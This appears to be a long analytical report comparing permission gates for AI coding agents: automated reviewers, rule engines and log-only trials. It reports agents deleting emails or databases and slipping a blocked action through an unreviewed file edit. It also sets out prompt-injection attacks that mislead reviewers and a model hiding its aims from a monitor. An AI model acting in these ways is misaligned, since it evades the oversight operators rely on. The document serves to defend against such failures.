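Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, and the company opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. To support the change, Anthropic cited a comparison of real sessions and an experiment in which auto mode stopped far more planted commands than paid testers did. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

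In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans, but the published test data come only from Claude Code. Many of the classifier's rules concern code, servers and stored files, so good results there are only indirect evidence of how well it would review an agent that handles correspondence.

Anthropic also added hard denials for actions that the classifier should never approve. The built-in example is sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes these from soft denials, which a user can lift by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Hard denials protect against the misreading of consent that caused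 most of the launch misses, but only for the actions on the list.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. Calls that stay within those limits run without review, but the agent must request approval for anything outside them. Since April 2026, users have been able to have a second agent review those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox keeps the same limits.

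Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The Codex reviewer sees more than Anthropic's. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. A reviewer like this could compare the $50,000 refund with the order record. It would also read any hostile text in that record, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Anthropic's trials favoured showing the reviewer less, but they used Anthropic's own classifier and test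 cases.

At launch, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This measure counts a user's approval as the right answer, even though careless approvals were one reason for building the reviewer. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of three main kinds. When the team included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%. The researchers often agreed that the additional attacks the reviewer allowed weren't serious enough to block.

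After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's turn. The user can then approve one denied action for one retry. But the retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. As in McGuinness's draft procedure, the approval is only one input to a new decision.

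### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic brought in two outside firms before making auto mode the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot with Anthropic, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of auto mode's miss rate in ordinary work.

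The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection on commission from Anthropic. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence for the reviewer, because the agents themselves resisted nearly all attacks. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer in the Codex results, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The comparison between the companies calls for some caution, because Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI released a newer Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

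### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, a paper by university researchers (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the least favorable results. The researchers wrote 128 prompts that made the user's general request clear but often left its scope unclear. In one, the user remarked that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", in a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Fixed rules determined which items the agent could touch in each case. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones.

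Part of this came from the exemption for edits inside the project folder, which covered 93 of the 253 actions. The test environments kept lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. In one case the researchers traced, the classifier blocked a command to cancel the wrong job, but an edit that removed the same job from the list went through without review. Agents made such edits when they couldn't find the usual command. Anthropic's current documentation still exempts edits in the working folder, apart from a list of protected files, so an operator who keeps live records there will probably have the same gap.

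The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one model, on four kinds of simulated task, with auto mode as it was in April. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account of the launch misses, in which the classifier also read vague requests as consent. The stress test contains many more such requests. Without tool results, the classifier also had little way of knowing which job belonged to whom.

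Overall, agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128. On high-impact targets, such as production systems, the gate caught somewhat more of the unsafe actions, but it also blocked 34.8% of the safe ones, compared with 9.2% on low-impact targets. The researchers suggest that the system could ask for confirmation, instead of refusing, when a risky action may well have been authorised by the user. This would bring back step-up approval in the cases where a model is least able to tell what the user meant.

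### What remains for people

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. At launch it conceded that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A cloud engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

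OpenAI cautions that a model hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want other kinds of monitoring alongside Auto-review.

The programmer Simon Willison doubts that any reviewer can spot a well-disguised attack. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals data, but the command that starts it looks like routine setup. Auto mode blocks some commands that download and run code, but it has to tell them apart from ordinary installations. Willison would rather keep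 dangerous tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

Auto mode can also lose a user's instruction when the conversation is compacted, as did the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier treats that as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation to find the instruction on each check, and compaction can remove it. For limits that must always apply, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which blocks the call before the classifier runs.

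## The case for rules written in advance

Some people would use standing rules to decide most calls, which goes much further than Anthropic's advice to write a deny rule for any limit that must always apply. A standing rule is an allow, ask or deny rule that someone writes before the agent acts and that applies to every matching call. It produces the same result for the same call every time, and people can read and test it before relying on it.

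The cloud company Oracle sums up its approach as "an agent never approves its own action". Having a second model review the action would also satisfy that principle, but Oracle's prototype uses ordinary software to apply company policy.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, ask whether a company can rule out an action, rather than how rarely an agent takes it. On a customer-service benchmark, upgrading the agent's model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. Current models would probably do better still, but even with a low average failure rate, a shop could lose $50,000 to one bad refund.

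The researchers then reviewed the requirements of three benchmarks for agents with a fixed job and found that conventional software could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on a tool's arguments. On one benchmark, for example, an agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it was only in the prompt. With checks in place, agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because they learned from a refusal what to correct.

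Those three benchmarks suit rules unusually well. Of the 80 safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify, and the rest all tested agents with a narrow job. The shop's refund agent also has a narrow job. The 74% is weak evidence about agents with broader jobs, such as one with a command line and access to the whole internet.

### The parts of a rule

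A rule in Cedar, AWS's rule language, identifies the calls it covers by principal (the user), action (the tool), resource (for AWS, the gateway) and context, which includes the tool's arguments. In plain words, the shop's rule might be that employees on the support team may use the refund tool, through the shop's gateway, for refunds of up to $500. In Cedar, with the gateway's identifier shortened, that becomes:

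```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The team comes from the employee's login token and the amount from the call. Cedar denies by default, refusing any call that no `permit` covers, so the $50,000 refund fails even though no rule mentions it. According to Cedar's documentation, it works this way so that readers only have to understand what each rule grants, not what it leaves out.

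This limit is easy to undo by accident. Suppose a colleague adds a `permit` that lets senior staff use the refund tool, without setting a maximum amount. One matching `permit` is enough to allow a call, so an agent working for a senior employee could refund $50,000. To protect the limit against later additions, the shop would write it as a `forbid` on amounts above 500, because any matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

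If Cedar runs into an error while evaluating a rule, even a `forbid`, it skips that rule and decides using the others. Its designers didn't want one faulty rule to make a working application refuse everything. But skipping a `forbid` may let a call through, whereas skipping a `permit` can only lead to a refusal. AWS checks new rules against the tools' schemas, which should catch many such errors, and customers can have AWS reject a rule if the check finds any problem.

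### When an allow rule and an ask rule both match

Suppose the shop's administrator has written a rule to ask before any use of the refund tool, and a support employee, tired of the prompts, has added a rule that allows it. The agent requests a $600 refund, which matches both. (Neither rule mentions an amount, because several of the products below match only names or text and can't test whether a number is above 500.)

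| System | How it resolves the conflict | The $600 refund |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | Any `forbid` wins | Refused, if the administrator wrote the ask rule as a `forbid` |
| Azure SRE Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Paid without a prompt |
| Docker Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Paid without a prompt |
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Held for approval |
| Codex | Most restrictive match wins | Held for approval |
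| Gemini CLI | Highest priority number wins | Depends on the numbers |

AgentCore has no ask rule, so an administrator must either permit or forbid a tool call. Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, has ask rules, but according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, a matching allow rule takes priority over them. Only an administrator can write an ask rule, but any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation, so the person whose work needs approval can lift the requirement. Microsoft presents this as a way to skip approval for a tool the user has already validated, but an administrator who wants a limit that users can't lift has to write a deny rule.

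Docker's *Permissions* documents the same order and advises narrowing the allow rule wherever confirmation is needed. In Claude Code, by contrast, an ask rule prompts even when a more specific allow rule also matches, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the same result for Codex, which applies rules to commands. Azure's order lets an administrator require approval for every tool except a few safe ones, while Claude Code's lets a developer allow a whole family of commands and still be asked about the dangerous one. Neither order allows the other's kind of exception, so someone who moves a set of rules unchanged from one product to the other may get the reverse of what they intended.

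Google's *Policy engine* describes how Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, ranks rules first by who wrote them and then by number. Each rule has a number from 0 to 999, which the software divides by 1,000 and adds to a base of 5 for administrators or 4 for users. An administrator's ask rule numbered 10 scores 5.010 and overrides a user's allow rule numbered 999, which scores 4.999. If the same user had written both rules, the allow rule would override the ask rule because its number is higher.

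### Ask rules with nobody there to ask

Azure's agent has two run modes. In Review mode, a matching ask rule pauses the agent until someone approves the call. In Autonomous mode, the same rule approves the call automatically. An administrator could write "ask before refunds", test it in Review mode and see the prompt. After a switch to Autonomous mode, the unchanged rule would approve every refund without a prompt.

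Gemini CLI does the opposite and treats an ask rule as a denial when it runs without a user. In Docker, the result depends on who wrote the rule. A more permissive mode chosen by the user overrides ask rules in the agent's configuration file, but a user's own "always ask" decision during a session still triggers a prompt. The shop's overnight refund would be paid under Azure's Autonomous mode and blocked under Gemini CLI, and a reader couldn't tell which from the word "ask" in the configuration.

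Azure administrators who want a prompt in both modes can use a hook, which is a script or model that checks the call before the rules apply. But a hook can also allow a call that a deny rule would block. Microsoft logs these overrides and lets only administrators create hooks. In review mode, approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure by default, so according to Microsoft an email goes out without an approval prompt unless a rule or hook covers it.

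### Writing rules and checking them

A developer can test a rule like any other software. In Codex, the developer can list commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks the list when it loads the rule. Codex also splits simple chains of commands before matching, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't let through `git add . && rm -rf /`, which would go on to delete files.

Rules that match the text of a command are still fragile. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses, which fails to match if the address begins with `https` instead of `http`. A missed match in an allow rule usually just causes an extra prompt, but in a deny rule it lets the command through to the next check, if there is one.

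Cedar's rules compare values instead of command text, but people can still make mistakes when writing them. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reproduces a worked example by AWS staff, with controls for a bank's trading agent. One control caps the total traded in a session at $60,000, and another requires approval for trades above $25,000. The example writes each as a separate `permit`, although one matching `permit` is enough to allow a trade. A $20,000 trade satisfies the second rule because it needs no approval, so it would go through even after the session had passed the cap. The cap as printed also adds up amounts from price lookups instead of trades. The approval rule checks for the word "approved" in the input to the approval tool, but the agent may have written that input. A careful reader can find these errors in a few lines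 of code, which nobody could do with a classifier, but the example was still published with them.

A model can draft the rules and a program can look for gaps in them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, had a model write rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks. They then used a solver, a program that either finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. It searches for a solution to

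∃ r, v: possible(r) ∧ rules(r, v) ∧ ¬safe(r, v)

Here r describes a call using a fixed set of facts, such as whether the recipient's address came from an untrusted email, and v is the verdict. A solution is a call for which the rules' verdict breaks a stated safety requirement. If a solution exists, the model revises the rules. When none exists, administrators review the rules, which stay fixed while the agent runs.

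The proof depends on the facts being right, and a model still supplies some of them at run time, including where a tool call's argument came from. If the model records a thief's account number as the customer's own, the rules will allow a payment to the thief even though they passed every check.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and the less predictable AgentDyn. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with human review. These are the results for an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

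| Benchmark and rules | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no defence | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| AgentDyn, its own rules | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn, rules from AgentDojo | 0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| AgentDojo, its own rules | 0% | 75.5% |
| AgentDojo, rules from AgentDyn | 0% | 22.4% |

Rules developed for the benchmark they were tested on stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 12 to 17 percentage points. Rules developed for the other benchmark stopped every attack, largely because they also blocked most of the ordinary work. Weaker drafting had a similar effect. With rules written by two other models without human review, the agent completed only about 30% of AgentDyn's tasks, though attacks still rarely succeeded.

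Checking a call against rules takes very little time. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that extracts every piece of text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies the operator's written policies. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for human review. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model commonly takes a second or more to respond.

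In a test by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. The attacks used known techniques, so the perfect score mainly shows that Aegis's patterns work as intended, and the team acknowledges that new variants may get through. A $50,000 refund contains no suspicious text, so only a written policy about amounts would stop it.

All six wrongful blocks were database queries containing an ordinary "or", which resembled an attack. Their rate can't be compared directly with auto mode's lower 0.4%, because the two tests used different calls. Fixed rules also err differently, because they block the same harmless query every time until someone makes an exception for that tool, and then allow it every time. An attacker who finds wording that the patterns miss can likewise reuse it until someone notices.

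### What the arguments of one call don't show

A rule about tools and amounts doesn't account for why an agent makes a call. In Oracle's example, a user asks to see this month's sales report and the agent tries to delete it. The user has permission to delete files, so a rule based on that permission would allow the deletion. The shop's rule would also allow a $400 refund to a customer who never complained. Oracle's prototype therefore also checks whether each action fits the user's request. Judging that from ordinary language probably requires a model, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the rules are meant to remove.

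A limit on each call also doesn't cap the total. An agent could pay a hundred refunds of $500, $50,000 in all, without breaking the shop's rule, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how such a rule can go wrong. Suppose transfers are capped at $5,000 in total and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule counts only completed transfers, it allows all three, $6,000 in all, because none has completed yet. Counting requests instead would block the third.

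Using these rules means losing part of what made Cedar attractive. The engine has to keep a history, and Cedar's formal analysis tools don't work on conditions about the past. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history covers only one session and at most 24 hours, and the caller supplies the session ID. If the shop's software opened a new session for each customer, the count would restart each time, and a daily cap on refunds would never take effect.

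Rule writers also have to foresee each case. When they don't, strict rules can block too much. In the ActGov results, an agent on unfamiliar tasks could do almost nothing under such rules. A permissive default can allow too much. In Azure's agent, a tool that matches no rule runs unless its own settings require approval. If the shop added a tool for issuing gift cards and forgot to write a rule for it, AgentCore would refuse every gift card, while Azure's agent might issue one for any amount. Specialists wrote these rules, but a separate experiment has tested rules written by ordinary users.

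### Approval for the exceptions

Supporters of fixed rules generally accept that some calls need judgment. They want rules to settle the routine calls and pick out the exceptions for approval. In an example about insurance claims, AWS suggests that the same policy can let an agent handle routine cases alone and require human sign-off on unusual ones. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a prototype built on Cedar in which operators can mark rules so that a match sends the call to a person.

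AgentCore can now enforce an approval even though its engine only allows or denies calls. A rule in AWS's documentation permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came through within the past hour. The shop could treat large refunds the same way. After the manager approved a refund through a separate tool, the call would go back to the engine, as it does in McGuinness's draft procedure. Unlike the bank example, this rule uses the approval tool's output instead of its input. It works only if that output really comes from the manager, which the engine can't check.

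The number of exceptions may be large. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to turn a policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar rules. Hong and colleagues had written the policy with GPT-5.2's help and had hand-coded checks for 23 of its 88 rules. The automatically generated Cedar rules covered more of the 88. Software checked each draft for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether it matched the policy's meaning.

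Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to the records. One of the two rules that applied most often required confirmation before any write. The researchers measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agent could still do its job. A hospital that adopted this policy would have to confirm nearly everything the agent wrote, so it would be wise to count the held calls in log-only mode first.

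## Logging first or enforcing from the start

A company can count the calls its rules would block without blocking any. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has two settings for this, which are easy to confuse because both use the value `LOG_ONLY`. One applies to a single rule and leaves the rest in force, while the other applies to the whole policy engine, so the gateway blocks nothing.

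| | Rule set to `ACTIVE` | Rule set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| **Engine set to `ENFORCE`** | The rule counts towards the verdict, and the gateway carries out the verdict | The engine only logs what the rule would have done; active rules still apply |
| **Engine set to `LOG_ONLY`** | The rule counts towards the verdict, but the gateway only logs it | The engine only logs what the rule would have done, and the gateway blocks nothing |

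Both settings default to enforcement, according to AWS. The engine's setting takes precedence, so an active rule in a log-only engine can't stop a call.

A log-only rule, even a `permit`, has no effect on any call. AgentCore refuses any call that no active `permit` covers, so if the shop put its only `permit` for refunds into log-only mode while the engine was enforcing, the gateway would refuse even the $50 refund. An administrator who switched every rule to log-only, expecting a harmless trial, would cut the agent off from all its tools. To watch all the rules without blocking anything, the administrator has to change the engine's setting instead.

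### A lower refund limit, from trial to enforcement

Suppose the shop's active rules let support staff pay refunds but forbid any above $5,000, and the manager wants to lower the limit to $500.

1. An administrator creates a second `forbid`, for refunds above $500, and sets it to `LOG_ONLY`. If she left the mode out, AgentCore would start enforcing the rule within seconds.
2. The engine evaluates the new rule on every request, alongside the active ones. Staff notice no difference. The results go to traces, which record how the gateway handled each request, and to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.
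3. After two weeks, the administrator finds that the rule would have stopped forty refunds, most of them legitimate and below $800. She raises the limit to $800 and watches for another week.
4. She promotes the rule by changing its mode to `ACTIVE`. It keeps its name, ID and definition.
5. If the rule then disrupts work, she can demote it to `LOG_ONLY`. The gateway stops enforcing it, but the engine goes on logging what it would have done.

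Demotion loosens control only if the rule is a `forbid`. Demoting a `permit` takes a permission away.

AWS counts matches and decision flips separately. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests to which a trial rule applied, while `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those where enforcing it would have changed the verdict. With the trial limit still at $500, three refunds would give these results:

| Refund | What happens | Match | Decision flip |
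|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Paid | No | No |
| $600 | Paid | Yes | Yes |
| $50,000 | Refused under the $5,000 limit | Yes | No |

The $50,000 refund is a match but not a flip, because the gateway refuses it anyway. Flips are therefore a better guide than matches to what promoting a rule would change. AWS treats a flip count that stays at zero as the sign that promoting a rule won't block current traffic.

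That sign is valid only for the rules active at the time, because the engine compares each trial rule only with the active rules. Suppose the shop tries out a `permit` for gift cards together with a `forbid` on gift cards above $100. The engine already refuses a $200 gift card because no active rule permits it, so the `forbid` records no flip. Once the shop promotes the `permit`, the `forbid` would record a flip for the same gift card. It is safer to promote such rules one at a time and check the counts in between.

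A third metric, `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, shows when the engine only partly evaluated the trial rules. If that happens often, a flip count of zero is unreliable, because the missing results could include flips. AWS suggests setting an alarm on this metric.

### Choosing a threshold from logged scores

Some rules depend on a score instead of a plain fact such as an amount. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced rules that use guardrails, which check text for prompt injection, harmful content or sensitive information. The rule compares the guardrail's confidence score with a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the rule blocks harmless requests, and if it is too high, attacks get through.

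AWS recommends starting in log-only mode with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic. If the shop has a set of messages that people have labelled harmless or malicious, it can calculate two figures for any threshold:

precision = malicious messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

recall = malicious messages flagged ÷ all malicious messages

Suppose the set contains 1,000 messages, 20 of them malicious, with these results:

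| Threshold | Messages flagged | Malicious among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 90% |

The lower threshold catches six more attacks but blocks 42 harmless messages instead of six. The better choice depends on what an attack could do and how much trouble a blocked message causes.

If the shop has no labelled set, AWS suggests having people classify a sample of messages with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and scores in the uncertain middle (0.4 to 0.7). The low-scoring messages are where the shop would find attacks that the guardrail wrongly scored as harmless.

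The trial threshold should probably be lower than the one the shop expects to use. AWS's guide describes the score metric in one place as covering every request and in another as covering requests that matched the rule. If only matches produce scores, a trial at 0.7 wouldn't show what a threshold of 0.5 would catch. A low threshold does no harm during the trial because the rule doesn't block anything yet.

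### Why log first

Enforcing a mistaken rule reliably blocks legitimate work. If a hospital had enforced the medical-records rules of Mondl and colleagues from the start, its agent would have been almost unable to update records.

Such mistakes are hard to foresee with agents. A company that writes rules for its staff knows roughly what they do all day, but an agent may use its tools in ways that whoever wrote the rules never considered. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* therefore tells customers to run new rules against live traffic in log-only mode and confirm that the verdicts are as expected before enforcing them.

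AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode*, the guide to an open-source gateway, recommends observing new policies on long-running agents for a week. Operators then adjust the rules, observe again briefly and switch to enforcement.

PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design note for a small database extension, makes log-only the default for new installations, on the grounds that enforcing refusals across many agents is "risky without observation". It also provides a middle mode that turns refusals into advice. AgentCore instead enforces by default, which has the advantage that the rule is on even if an administrator forgets the setting.

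### Earlier systems with a trial mode

Administrators of other software were logging before enforcing long before AI agents existed. SELinux, a security system for Linux, limits what each program can do. Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes* explains that in permissive mode, SELinux allows the operations it would normally refuse, but logs them. For a machine that has been running with SELinux off, Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* recommends starting in permissive mode, searching the log for denials, and enforcing if there are none. Enforcing immediately might cause programs to fail or prevent the machine from starting.

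Browsers offer something similar for content security policies, which restrict what a website's pages can load and run. If the site sends a policy in report-only form, the browser reports violations without blocking them. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* warns that this has no effect unless the site also specifies where to send the reports.

Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, can check each program against security standards before it starts. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes: `enforce` rejects a violation, `audit` logs it, and `warn` shows the user a warning. *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* advises operators to audit and warn at the level they eventually want to enforce. Logging remains useful after enforcement begins, because an operator who enforces an older version of a standard can log violations of the latest one. For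 custom rules, *Validating Admission Policy* likewise lets operators choose whether to deny, warn or audit each time they apply a rule to part of the system.

### Harm during the trial

An audit-only trial keeps a bad rule from disrupting the agent's work, but the agent can still do harm during the trial. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, mentions agents that leaked customer data or deleted critical databases. A log can help people reconstruct such an incident, but it can't undo a leak. If a gateway had monitored Summer Yue's inbox in audit-only mode, it would have recorded the deletion of her emails without preventing it.

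The sample policy in AI Agent Assembly's guide shows the danger of logging first. It has one rule against `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders, and another that removes access keys from an agent's output. The guide starts this policy in observe mode, which it labels "zero risk to running agents". Observe mode does keep the rules from disrupting the agents' work, but for the few days of the trial, an agent could delete folders and the gateway would pass on access keys unredacted. In the guide's mock-up of a dashboard, the deletion rule matches 31 times in 24 hours, and each of those commands would have run in observe mode.

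Red Hat recommends permissive mode for a first start but not for production systems, while AI Agent Assembly recommends observe mode in production. This may be partly because a test machine can run much the same programs as a production machine, whereas a test shop has no real customers writing to the agent.

This counts less against a trial if the agent has already been paying refunds without any limit for months. Two weeks of logging would then only prolong an existing risk, while wrong refusals would disrupt the work of staff who depend on the agent. With a new agent, the shop could enforce its rules from the first day. Wrong refusals would disrupt little because few people would depend on the agent yet, and a trial would expose the shop to losses it could have avoided.

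### Trials that never end

A temporary setting can also become permanent. The best figures on this come from email. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain ask receiving mail servers to reject messages that falsely use its name, or to treat them as spam. With the setting `p=none`, the owner asks for no action but can still request reports, which makes it the email equivalent of audit-only mode.

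In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record among the million most popular on 18 July 2026. Only 46.9% fully enforced DMARC, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. More than 90,000, about a fifth, published a bare `p=none` record that doesn't request reports, so their owners learn nothing from the trial. The Internet Society found a higher rate of enforcement, 64.0% of domains with a record, but that still left over a third in monitoring mode.

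These counts don't show how long a domain has been monitoring. In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) checked 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 were monitoring with reports, which the researchers recommend as a first step. Eight months later, about 11% of those had moved on, 1,257 to treating forged messages at least as spam and 968 to rejecting them all.

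Google and Yahoo may have contributed to this. In 2024 they began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, but they accept `p=none` to begin with, and Berezin observes that many domain owners stopped there. A company that checks only whether each agent has a policy engine could get the same result, since an engine in log-only mode would pass.

However, the data from Länge and colleagues also give some support to logging first. Of 662 domains that went from no record straight to treating forged messages as spam, with reports, 185 (28%) then went back to having no record. The researchers suspect that too many false positives caused this. Of the 1,281 domains that began by monitoring with reports, at most 68 (about 5%) went straight back to having no record. The comparison is rough, because the researchers also counted domains they couldn't reach as having no record, and they didn't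 ask owners why they changed course.

Email also differs from agents in who bears the loss. When a domain leaves its DMARC policy at `p=none`, much of the harm falls on the people who receive forged messages, whereas a shop that never enforces its refund limit loses its own money. The shop therefore has more reason to start enforcing, but a rule that protects customers' data could stay in log-only mode as long as many DMARC records have.

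### Enforcing some rules at once

A shop can choose rule by rule, enforcing rules against irreversible harm from the first day and trying out the rest in log-only mode. In the sample list of rules in AWS's guide, `RefundLimit` is enforced, while a filter for violent content is log-only. If the refund rule is wrong, some customers wait longer for their money, but an administrator can switch the rule to log-only in seconds.

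The shop can also enforce a loose limit while it tries out a strict one. In the earlier example, the agent can't pay a single refund of more than $5,000 while the shop learns how a $500 limit would affect its staff. Kubernetes lets operators do the same by setting each mode to a different level, for example enforcing the middle standard, `baseline`, while auditing against the stricter `restricted`.

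Dividing the agents into two groups is less convincing. In an example from AI Agent Assembly, the gateway enforces a team's policy except on agents whose names begin with `experimental-`, which it only observes. Those are presumably the agents people know least about. An agent's own start-up code can also request observe mode, which overrides the policy's default. A developer could therefore take an agent out of enforcement without changing the security team's policy.

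Human approval can reduce the risk during a log-only trial. AWS recommends it for tools that write to databases, send emails or move money, and builds it as a workflow separate from the policy engine, so it should still hold calls while the engine is in log-only mode. AWS lists the log-only trial before the approvals, but a team with a live agent would do better to set up the approvals first. In AI Agent Assembly's gateway, approvals are part of the policy, and observe mode suspends them along with the rest of it.

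Operators can also test a rule on past calls. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that refuses calls by default. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that it shows customers which recorded calls a proposed rule would block before they accept it. With a month of records, the shop could find, without a two-week trial, the forty refunds that a $500 limit would have stopped. A new agent has no records, so operators still have to use judgment or a live trial to set its first rules.

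Before testing a rule in log-only mode, the shop should decide when the trial will end. On Linux, a switch to permissive mode with the `setenforce` command lasts only until the next restart. AWS's guide to log-only mode describes no such limit, so the manager would have to set an end date and make someone responsible for switching the rule to enforcement or deleting it.

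## How often people stop a harmful action

Once the shop enforces its refund rule, every large refund waits for a manager, and the wait is only worthwhile if she refuses the bad ones. An approver's catch rate is the share of harmful calls that he or she stops. Researchers measure it by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting the refusals. Two studies from August 2026 measured something close to the catch rate and reported about 14% and about 60%.

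### One dangerous command per session

The lower figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published when it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, which they did in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

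Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With a sample this large, chance would move the testers' figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both auto mode and a tester stopped 137 commands (937 − 800, or 143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110.

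| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
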